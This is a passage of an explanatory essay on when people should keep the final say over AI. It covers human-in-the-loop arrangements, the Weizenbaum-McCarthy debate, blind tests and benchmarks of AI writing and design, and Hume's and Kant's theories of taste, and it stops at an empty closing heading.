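# Where human judgement should outperform AI: aesthetic, ethical and life-and-death decisions

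## What does it mean for a person to keep the final say over an AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help make many decisions that people used to make alone. They rank hospital patients by urgency, flag suspicious payments and draft the plans that executives sign. Many people think some decisions should stay with humans however capable these systems become. They most often cite matters of taste, questions of right and wrong, and the use of lethal force. This view conflates the claim that people judge such matters better than machines do with the claim that people should decide them even if machines would judge better.

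A film festival, for example, needs a poster, and its director has an AI system to help her choose among forty drafts from designers. The system might predict, for instance, how many tickets each draft would sell. It might rank the drafts and recommend the top one. Someone then decides on a draft. The festival's board may hold a veto, which lets it reject the director's choice but not choose a replacement. Finally, a person or a program carries out the decision by sending the file to the printer and posting it online.

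A forecast of ticket sales becomes a recommendation only once someone decides that the poster's purpose is to sell tickets, and that step is easy to miss. The festival might care more about pleasing its filmmakers, or about having a picture it will still like in twenty years. If the software company chose ticket sales as the goal when it built the system, it made part of the decision before the director opened any files. A shortlist has a similar effect, because a director who sees only the system's top three of forty drafts can't consider the other thirty-seven.

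To have the final say is to have the power to make or overturn a decision, not just advise on it or carry it out. In the simplest version of the case, the director decides and the AI system provides decision support by ranking, predicting or recommending. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026), a conceptual guide for managers, distinguishes more roles: who frames the problem, generates the options, challenges them, redirects the work, decides, and answers for the result. Jadad worries that these roles separate without anyone noticing, so that a named person still signs but the system does the framing and most of the choosing.

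### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People who design and regulate automated systems sort them by the human's role in the loop, their term for the cycle of choosing and acting.

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. If the festival's system picks draft 17 of the poster, the poster isn't published until the director approves it, even if the director is away on holiday.

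With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, the system picks draft 17 of a poster at nine and will publish it at noon unless the director cancels within those three hours. If she is on holiday and doesn't see it, the poster is still published.

When the human is *out of the loop*, the system picks and publishes the poster, and nobody who could step in is watching. The director may first see it on a wall. She can take it down and change the settings for next year, but she had no part in choosing it.

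A quick way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing, but that test leaves out how much the person can do. Suppose the system makes a separate poster for each of 50,000 visitors to the festival's website. Approving every one would stall the campaign, so the festival moves the director onto the loop and gives her a screen of averages. She can still stop the system, but she can no longer judge a poster before somebody sees it.

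Approval can also mean little, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary information. Jadad describes arrangements in which the AI drives the work and the human's presence has become a formality. The same framework also covers the opposite mistake of keeping a person in the loop where that makes the result worse, for example in defence against cyberattacks that unfold faster than people can react.

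### Two claims in one sentence

The "should" in "Human judgement should outperform AI" can express either an expectation, as in "the train should be here by six", or a demand.

Read as an expectation, the sentence is a *competence claim*, meaning that people make a certain kind of judgement better than AI does. Evidence can refute it. A test could give the director and the system the same draft posters for several festivals, use her choices in some towns and the system's in others, and compare ticket sales. If ticket sales are the wrong measure, a panel could judge which poster is better, though its members will disagree. With either measure, a win over last year's system is weak evidence that she would beat this year's.

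Read as a demand, it is an *authority claim*: people should make a certain decision even if an AI would make it better. Someone might argue that the festival belongs to the town and the poster is how the town presents itself, so a person who answers to the town should choose the poster. Higher ticket sales from the AI's posters would not refute that argument.

Evidence still bears on the authority claim, though less directly. Arguments for it usually rest on factual assumptions: that a person will actually answer for the outcome, that the people affected care who decided, and that the human with the final say is able to use it. Each of these can turn out to be false. Evidence about competence also matters, because if the system would make fewer mistakes, insisting on a person means accepting the extra ones. Those may mean some unsold tickets when the decision is about a poster, but in a hospital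 they may mean deaths, and a defender of human authority there has to explain why keeping it justifies them.

Surveys suggest that people hold both kinds of view and can tell them apart. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from a sample matched to the United States census. They separated resistance that fades as the technology improves from resistance that persists regardless of capability. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, where Friis works, the second kind covers a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, and respondents rejected AI in these roles even when the researchers presented it as better, faster and cheaper. For most other work, acceptance grew with performance.

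*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar result from two studies covering four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose the technology, but most of those who did said that proof of its benefits would not change their view. The paper takes this as a sign that their opposition comes from moral intuition rather than reasoning. The answers are not enough to show this, because someone with a carefully reasoned authority claim, which does not depend on benefits, would say the same. Neither survey can show that the people who hold such a view are right.

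### Weizenbaum's argument and his critics

The best-known early case for keeping some decisions from computers came from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. ELIZA scanned a typed sentence for keywords and used rules to turn it into a question or prompt, like a psychotherapist who lets the client do the talking. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that his secretary, while trying it out, asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. He was alarmed that people confided in such a simple program. He broke with his colleagues when some of them, including the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, proposed treating patients with such programs.

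In *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), Weizenbaum used "calculation" to mean applying logic until it reaches the only possible outcome, and he refused to call that judgement. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) highlights his related distinction between deciding, which a machine can do, and choosing, which he tied to having power over one's own ends. Weizenbaum did not deny that computers could rule on court cases or make psychiatric assessments, or that some of the results would be correct. He objected that they would always reach those results on "bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*).

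That is a strong authority claim. The same passage ends with a weaker claim, that since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This second claim is about competence, and Weizenbaum's repeated "now" means it could stop applying if someone learned how to make computers wise. Berry also quotes a further reason that Weizenbaum published in 1972, which is that if no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has any basis for challenging it.

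Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to pin the argument down. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, sets it out in three steps:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because part of human experience escapes description in any language.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of, and empathy for, human problems.

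Buchanan found the first step harder to apply than it looks, because people sometimes want anonymous treatment, as in voting. He also saw that, taken to its extreme, the argument would make the worst human decision maker better qualified than the best program ever written. Instead, he drew from the book a test for the human. A competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it. The director with her screen of averages would fail this test, which is still a useful description of what a final say requires.

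John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, was harsher. In his review, he called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and wrote that machine therapy "would be moral if it would cure people", as Smithsonian magazine quotes him. The two men then debated the point in April 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient lost in the process. He feared that patients of a computer would come to see themselves as objects, and that the practice would spread an image of human beings that did more harm than the culture could bear. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that lobotomy is no cure if it destroys essential parts of the personality. He thought it was too early to work on a psychiatric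 program, but asked what could be immoral about writing one, given the usual medical precautions for testing efficacy and side effects.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed less about the patients themselves than their tone suggests. If a program left patients thinking of themselves as objects, McCarthy could count that as a side effect and reject the program. His test would miss damage to the wider culture, because a trial on patients would not detect it. But Weizenbaum stated only that he believed this damage would occur, and gave no way to check.

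Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed more deeply about understanding. In his reply, Weizenbaum set no upper bound on a computer's intelligence, but held that it must remain alien to a certain range of human affairs because a computer does not grow up as a human being does. That would be a limit on computers' competence however much they improved. McCarthy countered that people who are deaf, mute and blind have very different experience from other people, yet arrive at a surprisingly similar view of the world. The example supports him less than he thought, since these people still have a human body, a childhood and a family life. Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, took a middle position in a note he sent to McCarthy, *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976). He accepted that a cultural gulf would make a computer unsuitable as a judge or psychiatrist, but called this a technical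 judgement and not a moral one. If he is right, a machine that closed the gulf would remove the objection. Kuipers also insisted that a human must be responsible for any act of a machine, at least until someone knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.

Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) still placed no limit on what a program might learn about people, and said it might one day know more about them than they know about themselves. He added that this was only his opinion and that the problem was not yet ready to be worked on.

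By the end of 2026, general-purpose AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, complete software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and talk fluently about nearly anything, including their users' private troubles. Weizenbaum called this last use obscene, but it has become ordinary. Smithsonian magazine cites a 2025 study in which 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one regularly. Success at proofs and programs does not automatically carry over to posters or verdicts, because a proof can be checked and a program either runs or fails. But people have so often been wrong about what machines cannot do that each such claim needs to be tested on current systems.

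### Why taste, ethics and killing

The dispute of the 1970s already covered aesthetic, ethical and life-and-death decisions. Weizenbaum said that in the Vietnam War, officers with no idea of what went on inside their computers had, in effect, let them choose which hamlets to bomb. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote about the other two kinds of decision in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. He agrees that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human, and warns against "lazy delegation to machines" in moral decisions. He adds that people whom others trust for "ethical and esthetic leadership" should have to earn it on the same grounds.

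These cases are hard either because people disagree about the right answer or because nobody can undo a mistake. Disagreement is the problem with taste. No later event will reveal that draft 17 was the best poster, and ticket sales measure something else, so an experimenter can score the machine only against the opinions of other people, who differ. Many moral questions have the same problem with far more at stake, and for some, such as whether to withdraw life support, a mistake is also irreversible.

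With lethal force, there is often a fact of the matter, such as whether the man in the truck was a fighter, and in principle one could count how often a soldier and a machine get it right. But an officer on the loop who reacts even a second late cannot undo a killing the way a festival director can take down a poster an hour later. This is why the dispute over weapons centres on those that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

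Taste is the easiest of the three to experiment on. Researchers can show the same pictures or poems to thousands of people without revealing which ones a machine made, then repeat the comparison when a better system comes out.

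## Can AI make and judge art, writing and design as well as people can?

Making something and judging it are different skills, and researchers test them in different ways. An image model may draw a striking poster but be very bad at picking the best of forty. So far AI has done better at making than at judging, at least when the work is short.

### Poems and passages in blind tests

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave people a mix of poems by ChatGPT and by writers such as Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath. *Readers pick ChatGPT over legendary poets* (Gülen, 2024) reports that readers couldn't tell which were which. When 696 new participants rated the poems on qualities such as beauty and emotional impact, they often favoured ChatGPT's.

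That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, and the study now matters mostly for what it showed about readers. The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, notes that in many such tests people can separate the machine's work from the human's fairly well, but mistake which is which. He suspects that the effect is especially strong in poetry, where newcomers and regular readers have very different ideas of what is good, or even coherent. If he is right, a test on the general public can't settle whether the poems were any good, though a test on trained readers might.

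*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared prose by 28 writers with prose by three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Nearly all the writers came from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They worked from the same brief, which contained twenty excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen in the passage.

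Readers then saw two passages with the same content, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They picked the better written one or, in a separate comparison, the one closer to the author's style. The 28 writers served as the trained readers, though none judged their own work. Another 516 college-educated people, recruited online, served as general readers. The two groups made 10,920 choices in total.

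In the first round the models were only prompted, meaning that they had just the brief to work from. The trained readers rejected the results, while the general readers split evenly on style and leaned towards the AI on quality. For the second round the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they continued its training on a chosen set of texts. They did this separately for 30 living authors, using each author's complete works except the passage that the model would have to imitate. The trained readers then preferred the AI's writing.

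| How often readers chose the AI passage | Prompted, for quality | Prompted, for style | Fine-tuned, for quality | Fine-tuned, for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers | about 27% | about 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | about 57% | about 51% | 70% | 80% |

These preferences look smaller as percentages than as the odds ratios in the paper. The trained readers' 74 percent preference for the fine-tuned model's style, for example, corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16. That ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. The table's percentages for prompted text come from the same conversion.

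The reversal seems to have happened partly because fine-tuning removed most of the chatbot habits that trained readers disliked. Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. In the first round, the more machine-like Pangram rated a passage, the less the trained readers liked it, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. General readers had never minded the chatbot style much, but the trained readers slightly preferred the AI's prose to their colleagues' once that style was gone.

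*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) gives starker figures, with 28 expert and 131 lay judges. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of cases when the models had only a prompt, and the AI text in 62 percent after fine-tuning. But these figures count the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, and a majority vote magnifies a preference that individuals share. The writers, authors, models and expert agreement scores are the same as in the earlier paper, so this looks like a second analysis of one experiment and shouldn't count as a replication.

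It also gives the judges' reasons. Lay judges praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One marked down an imitation of David Foster Wallace for its "unbearably long" sentences, although Wallace was known for very long sentences and the brief asked for his style. Experts wrote more and discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the rhythm of particular lines.

The contest was also a narrow test of whether AI can write better than people. The writers were imitating other authors rather than writing as themselves. Nobody compared the AI passages with the originals, since readers might have recognised those or found them online. The fine-tuned models were trained on everything an author had published, whereas the writers were given twenty excerpts. And 450 words leave little room for plot or character development. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of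 fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's worth of raw text at $81, but that excludes the human work of turning the text into a novel.

Tests of whole short stories have produced mixed results. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes an informal blind test in which readers liked AI stories better than one by a published author. Appel, Malecki and colleagues found the opposite when they measured how absorbed readers were. They wrote 100 prompts for an entertaining short story and gave each one to a student and to ChatGPT. The 380 readers were less absorbed in ChatGPT's stories. Readers can think a story is well written without being absorbed in it, so the two measures can favour different stories.

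### What a name does to the verdict

These findings depend on hiding who wrote what, which bookshops and festivals don't do. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested how readers respond when they are told who wrote a story. In their first experiment, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on similar themes. The researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, whether a person or an AI had written the story.

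Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers liked the AI stories better, especially when they wrongly believed a person had written them. So the AI's text and the human byline each helped. There were many readers but only three stories on each side, so one weak human story could account for much of the preference for AI writing. It could not account for the effect of the byline, because the same stories appeared under both labels.

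*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) tested how labelling texts as human or AI affects readers' judgement of them. It used *Exercises in Style*, a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 retold the story in 30 of those styles, and 556 people chose whether its version or Queneau's, in English translation, better fitted the style. They chose GPT-4's version 55 percent of the time without labels, 48 percent with true labels and 62 percent with the labels swapped.

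Thirteen AI models took the same test, and the labels swayed them more than they swayed people. The models chose GPT-4's version 49 percent of the time without labels, 30 percent with true labels and 64 percent with swapped ones. To check whether Queneau's fame was responsible, Haverals and Martin tried other wordings on the models. The bias persisted even when the labels were "a human" and "an award-winning AI". They suggest that the models learned the bias from human writing and ratings during training. Anyone who uses an AI model to judge a competition should hide the entrants' names from it.

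Other researchers have tried to remove people's prejudice against AI writing. Justin Berg of the University of Michigan and his colleagues gave readers identical text and varied what they believed about it. They tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration. None of these changes reliably helped, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Readers who thought AI was involved found the work less authentic and enjoyed it less.

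However, people may rate a story lower without being less willing to pay for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half of their 654 participants that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. The AI label lowered the ratings but not the amount readers would pay to finish the story.

*Know Your Author* (2026) found no clear effect. About 250 people read a short story with a human label, an AI label or no label, and the average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively. These differences were small enough to be chance, though an experiment of that size would probably miss a modest effect. Ratings were higher with the human label than with the AI label, as is usual, but they were lowest with no label, which a simple prejudice against AI would not explain. Together, the experiments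 suggest that a human byline usually raises ratings, by an amount that varies with the text and the question asked.

Whether readers are wrong to let an author label affect their judgement depends on what they are judging. Someone who enjoys a story less after learning that nobody lived through anything like it isn't misreading the text, because part of what they enjoyed was the thought of a person behind it. But Haverals and Martin asked judges which passage better fitted a given style. The author's identity has no bearing on that, so a judge who changes their answer when the labels are swapped is making a mistake.

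### Judging design, and the agreement ceiling

Researchers test a system's judgement by asking it to pick the better of two works and comparing its choice with people's. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) did this for graphic design, including posters, using ten professional designers in two panels of five. Four image generators each produced a design for every brief, and each designer on a panel compared the designs two at a time. The panels covered nine criteria, such as visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography, with 80 briefs for each.

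A system's score is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the majority of the panel, so guessing earns 0.5. Zhu and colleagues tested nine off-the-shelf systems, including three programs built to score images and six vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. The best was an image scorer whose training included more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI images, and it scored 0.543. The researchers then trained a small model on the designers' own votes, and it scored 0.611.

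The score is less weak than it sounds, because no system could be expected to get near 1.0. The designers disagreed with one another, splitting three to two on almost half of the pairs. Such a test therefore needs an *agreement ceiling*, the score that one human judge gets when measured against other human judges. A system that scored above it would be better than a typical designer at predicting designers' choices, but that wouldn't make it better at design.

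Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling at 0.741, which is 0.241 above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The trained model scores 0.611, covering about 46 percent of that distance, while the best off-the-shelf system covers about 18 percent.

The ceiling of 0.741 is too high, though. It measures how often a designer agrees with the majority of all five, which includes the designer's own vote. For this reason, five people voting by coin toss would score 0.69. A fairer measure would compare each designer with the majority of the other four and count a tie as half a match. In a three-to-two split, a designer on the larger side would then face a tie, and one on the smaller side would disagree with three of the other four. The published vote splits are enough to recalculate the ceiling this way.

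| How the five designers voted | Share of pairs | Designer's score, own vote included | Designer's score against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Against a ceiling of 0.60, the small trained model is about level with a designer. The comparison somewhat overstates its ability, because the model learned from the votes of the same designers it was predicting, and 0.611 was the best result among several versions. It also did only slightly better on pairs where all five designers agreed (0.653) than on pairs where they split three to two (0.602). A sixth designer would presumably find the clear cases much easier. So the model matches designers on average, but it isn't good at what a client would most want, spotting the design that everyone in the trade can see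 is worse.

By the paper's measures, designers agree about graphic design roughly as much as ordinary people agree about films. They agree most on whether the text in the brief appears correctly, and least on colour harmony. "Taste" covers both, but a machine can learn more where people agree more.

Some of the vision-language models' disagreement with the designers came from the position of the images rather than from taste. When the researchers swapped the two images, the models often chose the same side again, from 44 percent of the time for one model to 87 percent for another. On the pairs where a model chose the same image both times, its agreement with the designers rose to between 0.55 and 0.66. All six models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the largest had 33 billion parameters. The test did not include the strongest commercial systems.

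An AI that tends to pick the same side can also score very well if the test usually puts the right answer there. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in the pilot version of its own test, TasteBench, which had 250 pairs of posters, logos, book covers, technical diagrams and similar items, judged by three human experts. The better item came first in 95.6 percent of the pairs, so a program that always answered "the first one" without looking at either item would score 0.956. A program that looked for a telltale word in the file names would score 0.912.

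Shuffling the order and cleaning up the file names fixes both faults, but a third is harder to fix. Even after shuffling, all five vision-language models got every pair right in the book, brand and technology categories, where the human experts had also been unanimous. Those pairs were too easy to distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one. Only the visual category separated the models, with scores between about 0.84 and 0.91. The meaning of a score depends on how hard the pairs are and how far people agree about them, so 0.9 on TasteBench can't be compared with 0.6 on TASTE.

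### Stronger models

The best evidence on the strongest models comes from *AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve systems on the look of web pages. Seven were frontier models, the most capable of their time, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first task, the models rated pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as colour and layout. Their rankings correlated with those of professional designers at between 0.50 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. This is moderate agreement, but it may be closer to the human level than it looks, because designers often disagree with one another.

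That excuse applies less to the next task, because the researchers damaged sound pages themselves, for example by spoiling the spacing or the colours, and so knew the right answers. Claude Opus 5 did best, telling the damaged page from the original 91 percent of the time, but it named the right kinds of fault and marked exactly where they were in only 24.7 percent of cases. That second figure shows a weakness, but without a designer's score on the same strict test, it doesn't show that people do better.

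Deng and colleagues also asked two of the frontier models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max, to rate the damaged pages. In more than 80 percent of cases, they gave the same overall rating as before the damage. Such a model can produce sensible average ratings over many pages and still be no help to a designer choosing between two drafts that differ in only one respect, as drafts often do.

The same models were better at repairing damaged pages than at explaining what was wrong with them. Claude Opus 5 repaired 75.6 percent of the pages, often after a faulty diagnosis. Some models hardly needed to see the page. Without the screenshot, Kimi-K3's success rate fell only from 57.3 to 53.8 percent, because it could find the problem in the code. A correct diagnosis helped with the repair, but a model's skill at diagnosis predicted its skill at repair only weakly.

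When the frontier models designed pages from scratch, another AI model, GPT-5.4, scored their work between 2.78 and 3.18 out of 5, on a scale adjusted to match designers' ratings. Using AI as the judge is now common because designers are expensive, but it means that any assessment of AI's work depends on how well AI can judge it.

*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares image models with award-winning human work. Chen and colleagues reconstructed a brief for each of 403 winning designs, including 100 posters, without specifying how the design should look. Six commercial models produced designs from these briefs, and a single AI judge scored everything without knowing which works had won awards. One model, ArtArk, scored slightly higher on average than the winners, with 79.6 against 78.3 out of 100 for posters, while the other five scored lower. All six models fell short on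 originality but beat the winning posters on visual organisation.

ArtArk's win is open to question. The project's code is in an online repository under ArtArk's own name, and the only judge was a machine, which gave some posters odd scores. For a festival of outsider art, it gave 72 to the poster the jury chose as the winner and 85.5 to ArtArk's. The jury may have chosen poorly, or it may have valued something that the machine failed to detect or marked down as disorder. The scores can't settle which, because they come from the same machine.

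The overall result also depends on how much originality should count, which no experiment can determine. Chen and colleagues gave it 30 percent of the total. If it counted for more than about 43 percent, ArtArk's posters would score lower overall than the winners. Choosing the percentage requires deciding what posters are for, a judgement much like the software company's decision to rank drafts by ticket sales.

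### Do these experiments measure quality?

These studies directly measure preference, and whether that is evidence of quality depends on who holds the preference and why. The general readers in the prose experiment agreed only slightly with one another about quality, at about 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their votes still clearly favoured the AI overall, but this reflects a weak shared liking for text that is easy to read, alongside large differences in individual taste.

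The trained readers' agreement was much higher, at 0.41 for quality in the first round and 0.67 in the second. They also gave matching reasons. Two of them, judging separately, marked down the same imitation of the French writer Annie Ernaux for explaining too much. This suggests they were responding to something in the text. But they had been through similar programmes and were all aged 25 to 35, so their agreement may partly reflect the taste of a particular school.

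Some of the writers came to doubt their own verdicts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after telling them which passages were by AI. One admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more original one. The writer already knew the answer, so this might be an excuse, but it might also be a fair criticism of the method. A quick choice between two short passages favours writing that pleases immediately, which strange or difficult work often doesn't.

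Blind tests of short texts offer little evidence that lay readers think people write better than AI. These readers often prefer the AI's text, though they found the students' stories more absorbing. Trained readers judged people better than prompted models in 2024, but judged a fine-tuned model from the same year slightly better than people at the narrow task of imitating an author for a page. In design, people still seem to be ahead on originality, though this result depends on a machine's measure of it.

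There is fairly good support for the claim that people are better than AI at finding exactly what is wrong with a design, although frontier models have not yet been compared with designers on the same test. A small model predicted which design a panel would prefer about as well as one of the panel's members did. It had learned its preferences from the panel, so this result doesn't show whether it can judge designs or only imitate the panel's judgements. None of these experiments checked people's opinions again a year later, so the results can't help a festival director choose a picture that the town will still like in twenty years.

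## Whose taste should decide if a machine can predict what people will like?

Suppose a later system could predict exactly how much everyone in town would like each of the forty posters, now and in twenty years. Even then, the festival director might not know which poster is best or which one she should choose. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what a judgement of taste is, and their answers imply different uses for such predictions.

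### Hume's practised judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume observes in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that people say there is no disputing about tastes, yet would laugh at anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton. He resolves this conflict by arguing that some people judge better than others. A true judge has good sense, notices small details, has practised judging a particular art, has compared many works and is free of prejudice. For Hume, the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste.

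David Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what he means by noticing details. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One finds a hint of leather in it and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The damaged web pages in the design experiments allow a similar check, because the researchers knew which flaws they had added.

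Hume treats who counts as a true judge as a question of fact. What those judges will say is then also a fact, and a machine could predict it. But the judges' verdict would still be the standard, so if the machine disagreed with them, it would be wrong. For Hume, beauty belongs to feeling, so a machine that feels nothing about a poster has no verdict of its own to add. The machine would also have to learn from the right people's judgements. Hume thought true judges were rare and warned that showy work pleases at first but soon loses its appeal, so this year's ticket sales would be poor training data.

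He also saw that two judges can differ without either being at fault, because of their temperament or the period and country they live in. A reader's favourite might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. A score averaged across readers of these ages may not reflect the taste of any of them.

The weak point is how to find the judges, a question Hume calls "embarrassing." He answers that people must argue it out, as they do other disputed facts. Hume was too confident in his own taste. He thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby equal to Milton, but Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has outlasted most of what Addison wrote. A model trained on the best critics of 1757 would have learned their mistake too.

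### Judging for oneself

Immanuel Kant argues in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) that nobody else's verdict can replace one's own. Someone who calls a poem beautiful claims that everybody ought to agree, but has no proof, and a hundred other people's praise is not a valid ground for the judgement. Similarly, a diner who is told that a dish contains only their favourite ingredients still has to taste it to judge it.

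On this view, a machine trained on designers' votes has the wrong kind of evidence, however many votes it has. It could still be useful, because Kant allows that disagreement may rightly make people doubt their own judgement, just as they might doubt their eyes if they saw a wood in the distance where everyone else saw a town. The machine's prediction could therefore give the director good reason to look again at a draft she had dismissed.

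Kant's example of a young poet shows that this settles little about who decides. The poet is sure that his poem is beautiful, whatever his friends and the public think, but he wants recognition and may adapt to their taste without changing his mind. In the same way, the director could think the machine's choice ugly and still hang it because the town will like it. But if Kant is right, she can't find it beautiful just because the machine predicts that the town will like it.

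The British philosopher Richard Wollheim gave a related idea its modern name, the *acquaintance principle*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) quotes him as saying that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects". He added that one person can pass such judgements to another only within very narrow limits.

A program that forecasts a poster's success from the designer's earlier sales clearly fails this test, but a vision-language model at least processes the picture. Whether that counts as experience depends on whether experience must involve feeling, which the principle leaves open. The answer hardly matters to the director, because she can't adopt the verdict as her own without looking at the poster herself.

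Philosophers still dispute the acquaintance principle. A good photograph seems enough for judging many paintings, and some conceptual art consists mainly of an idea that a description can convey. Sauchelli, in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (2023), argues that such cases don't defeat the principle. Robert Hopkins thinks it can be read in two quite different ways. In the debate he helped to shape, those who reject second-hand verdicts now fall into two groups. One holds that such verdicts can't give knowledge of a work's value. The other accepts that they can, but thinks there is another reason not to rely on them. Only the first group has to deny that a person could learn from a machine that a poster is good.

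### Critics, machines and the taxi to the finish line

The obvious objection is that people often rely on other people's taste. In *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, Nanay asks why anyone should read film critics if nothing they say can justify a judgement of the film. Nguyen (2017) points out in *The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony* that people also choose where to study art based on what others tell them. If a critic's recommendation is a good enough reason to buy a ticket, a prediction from a machine with a better record should be too.

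The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two common doubts about critics that strengthen this objection. Aaron Meskin argues that people who pass on aesthetic verdicts often lack the education to judge or are insincere out of snobbery. The other doubt is that listeners can't check a critic's reliability, because agreeing with a critic shows only that they share the critic's taste. A machine has no social standing to protect, though it can learn prejudices from human ratings. A viewer can also compare hundreds of its predictions with her own reactions. A good record would show only that it can predict what she likes, which is all she needs to choose a film.

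The best reply separates learning that a work is good from appreciating it. Even Meskin, who accepts that testimony could in principle give knowledge of a work's value, grants that it can't supply the experience. Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, explains why this matters by comparing appreciation to a game. Players try to win, but for many of them the point is to play. Likewise, people looking at art try to judge it correctly, but what they value is the looking, comparing and interpreting. If they take someone else's verdict, they skip the activity they value.

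Someone can see a work for themselves and still rely on others to judge it. Nguyen describes Brandon, who goes round museums with an audio guide. He looks at every painting it mentions, finds every detail it points out and accepts each verdict only once he can see the reason for it, but he never looks at anything else. Brandon satisfies the acquaintance principle, yet he has left most of the judging to the guide. An AI system that picked the paintings and described what to notice could put anyone in his position, as could one that showed the director only three of forty drafts.

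*Autonomy and aesthetic valuing* objects that this account misunderstands the value of aesthetic beliefs. The objection has some force. A reader who happily spends a month on a theory about a novel, then discovers that it rests on a misprint, usually feels cheated, which suggests that they wanted to be right as well as to enjoy the work. But even a reader who cares a great deal about being right may want to reach the right view unaided.

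So the reply applies to appreciation, which no one can do for someone else. It gives the director no special right to choose the poster, because the townspeople can appreciate a picture that a machine selected. The reply matters more when a decision is supposed to express someone's appreciation. If a festival's jury awards its prize to a film that none of them has watched, the award is a sham, even if they would have chosen the same film after watching it.

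### Whose standards should a model follow?

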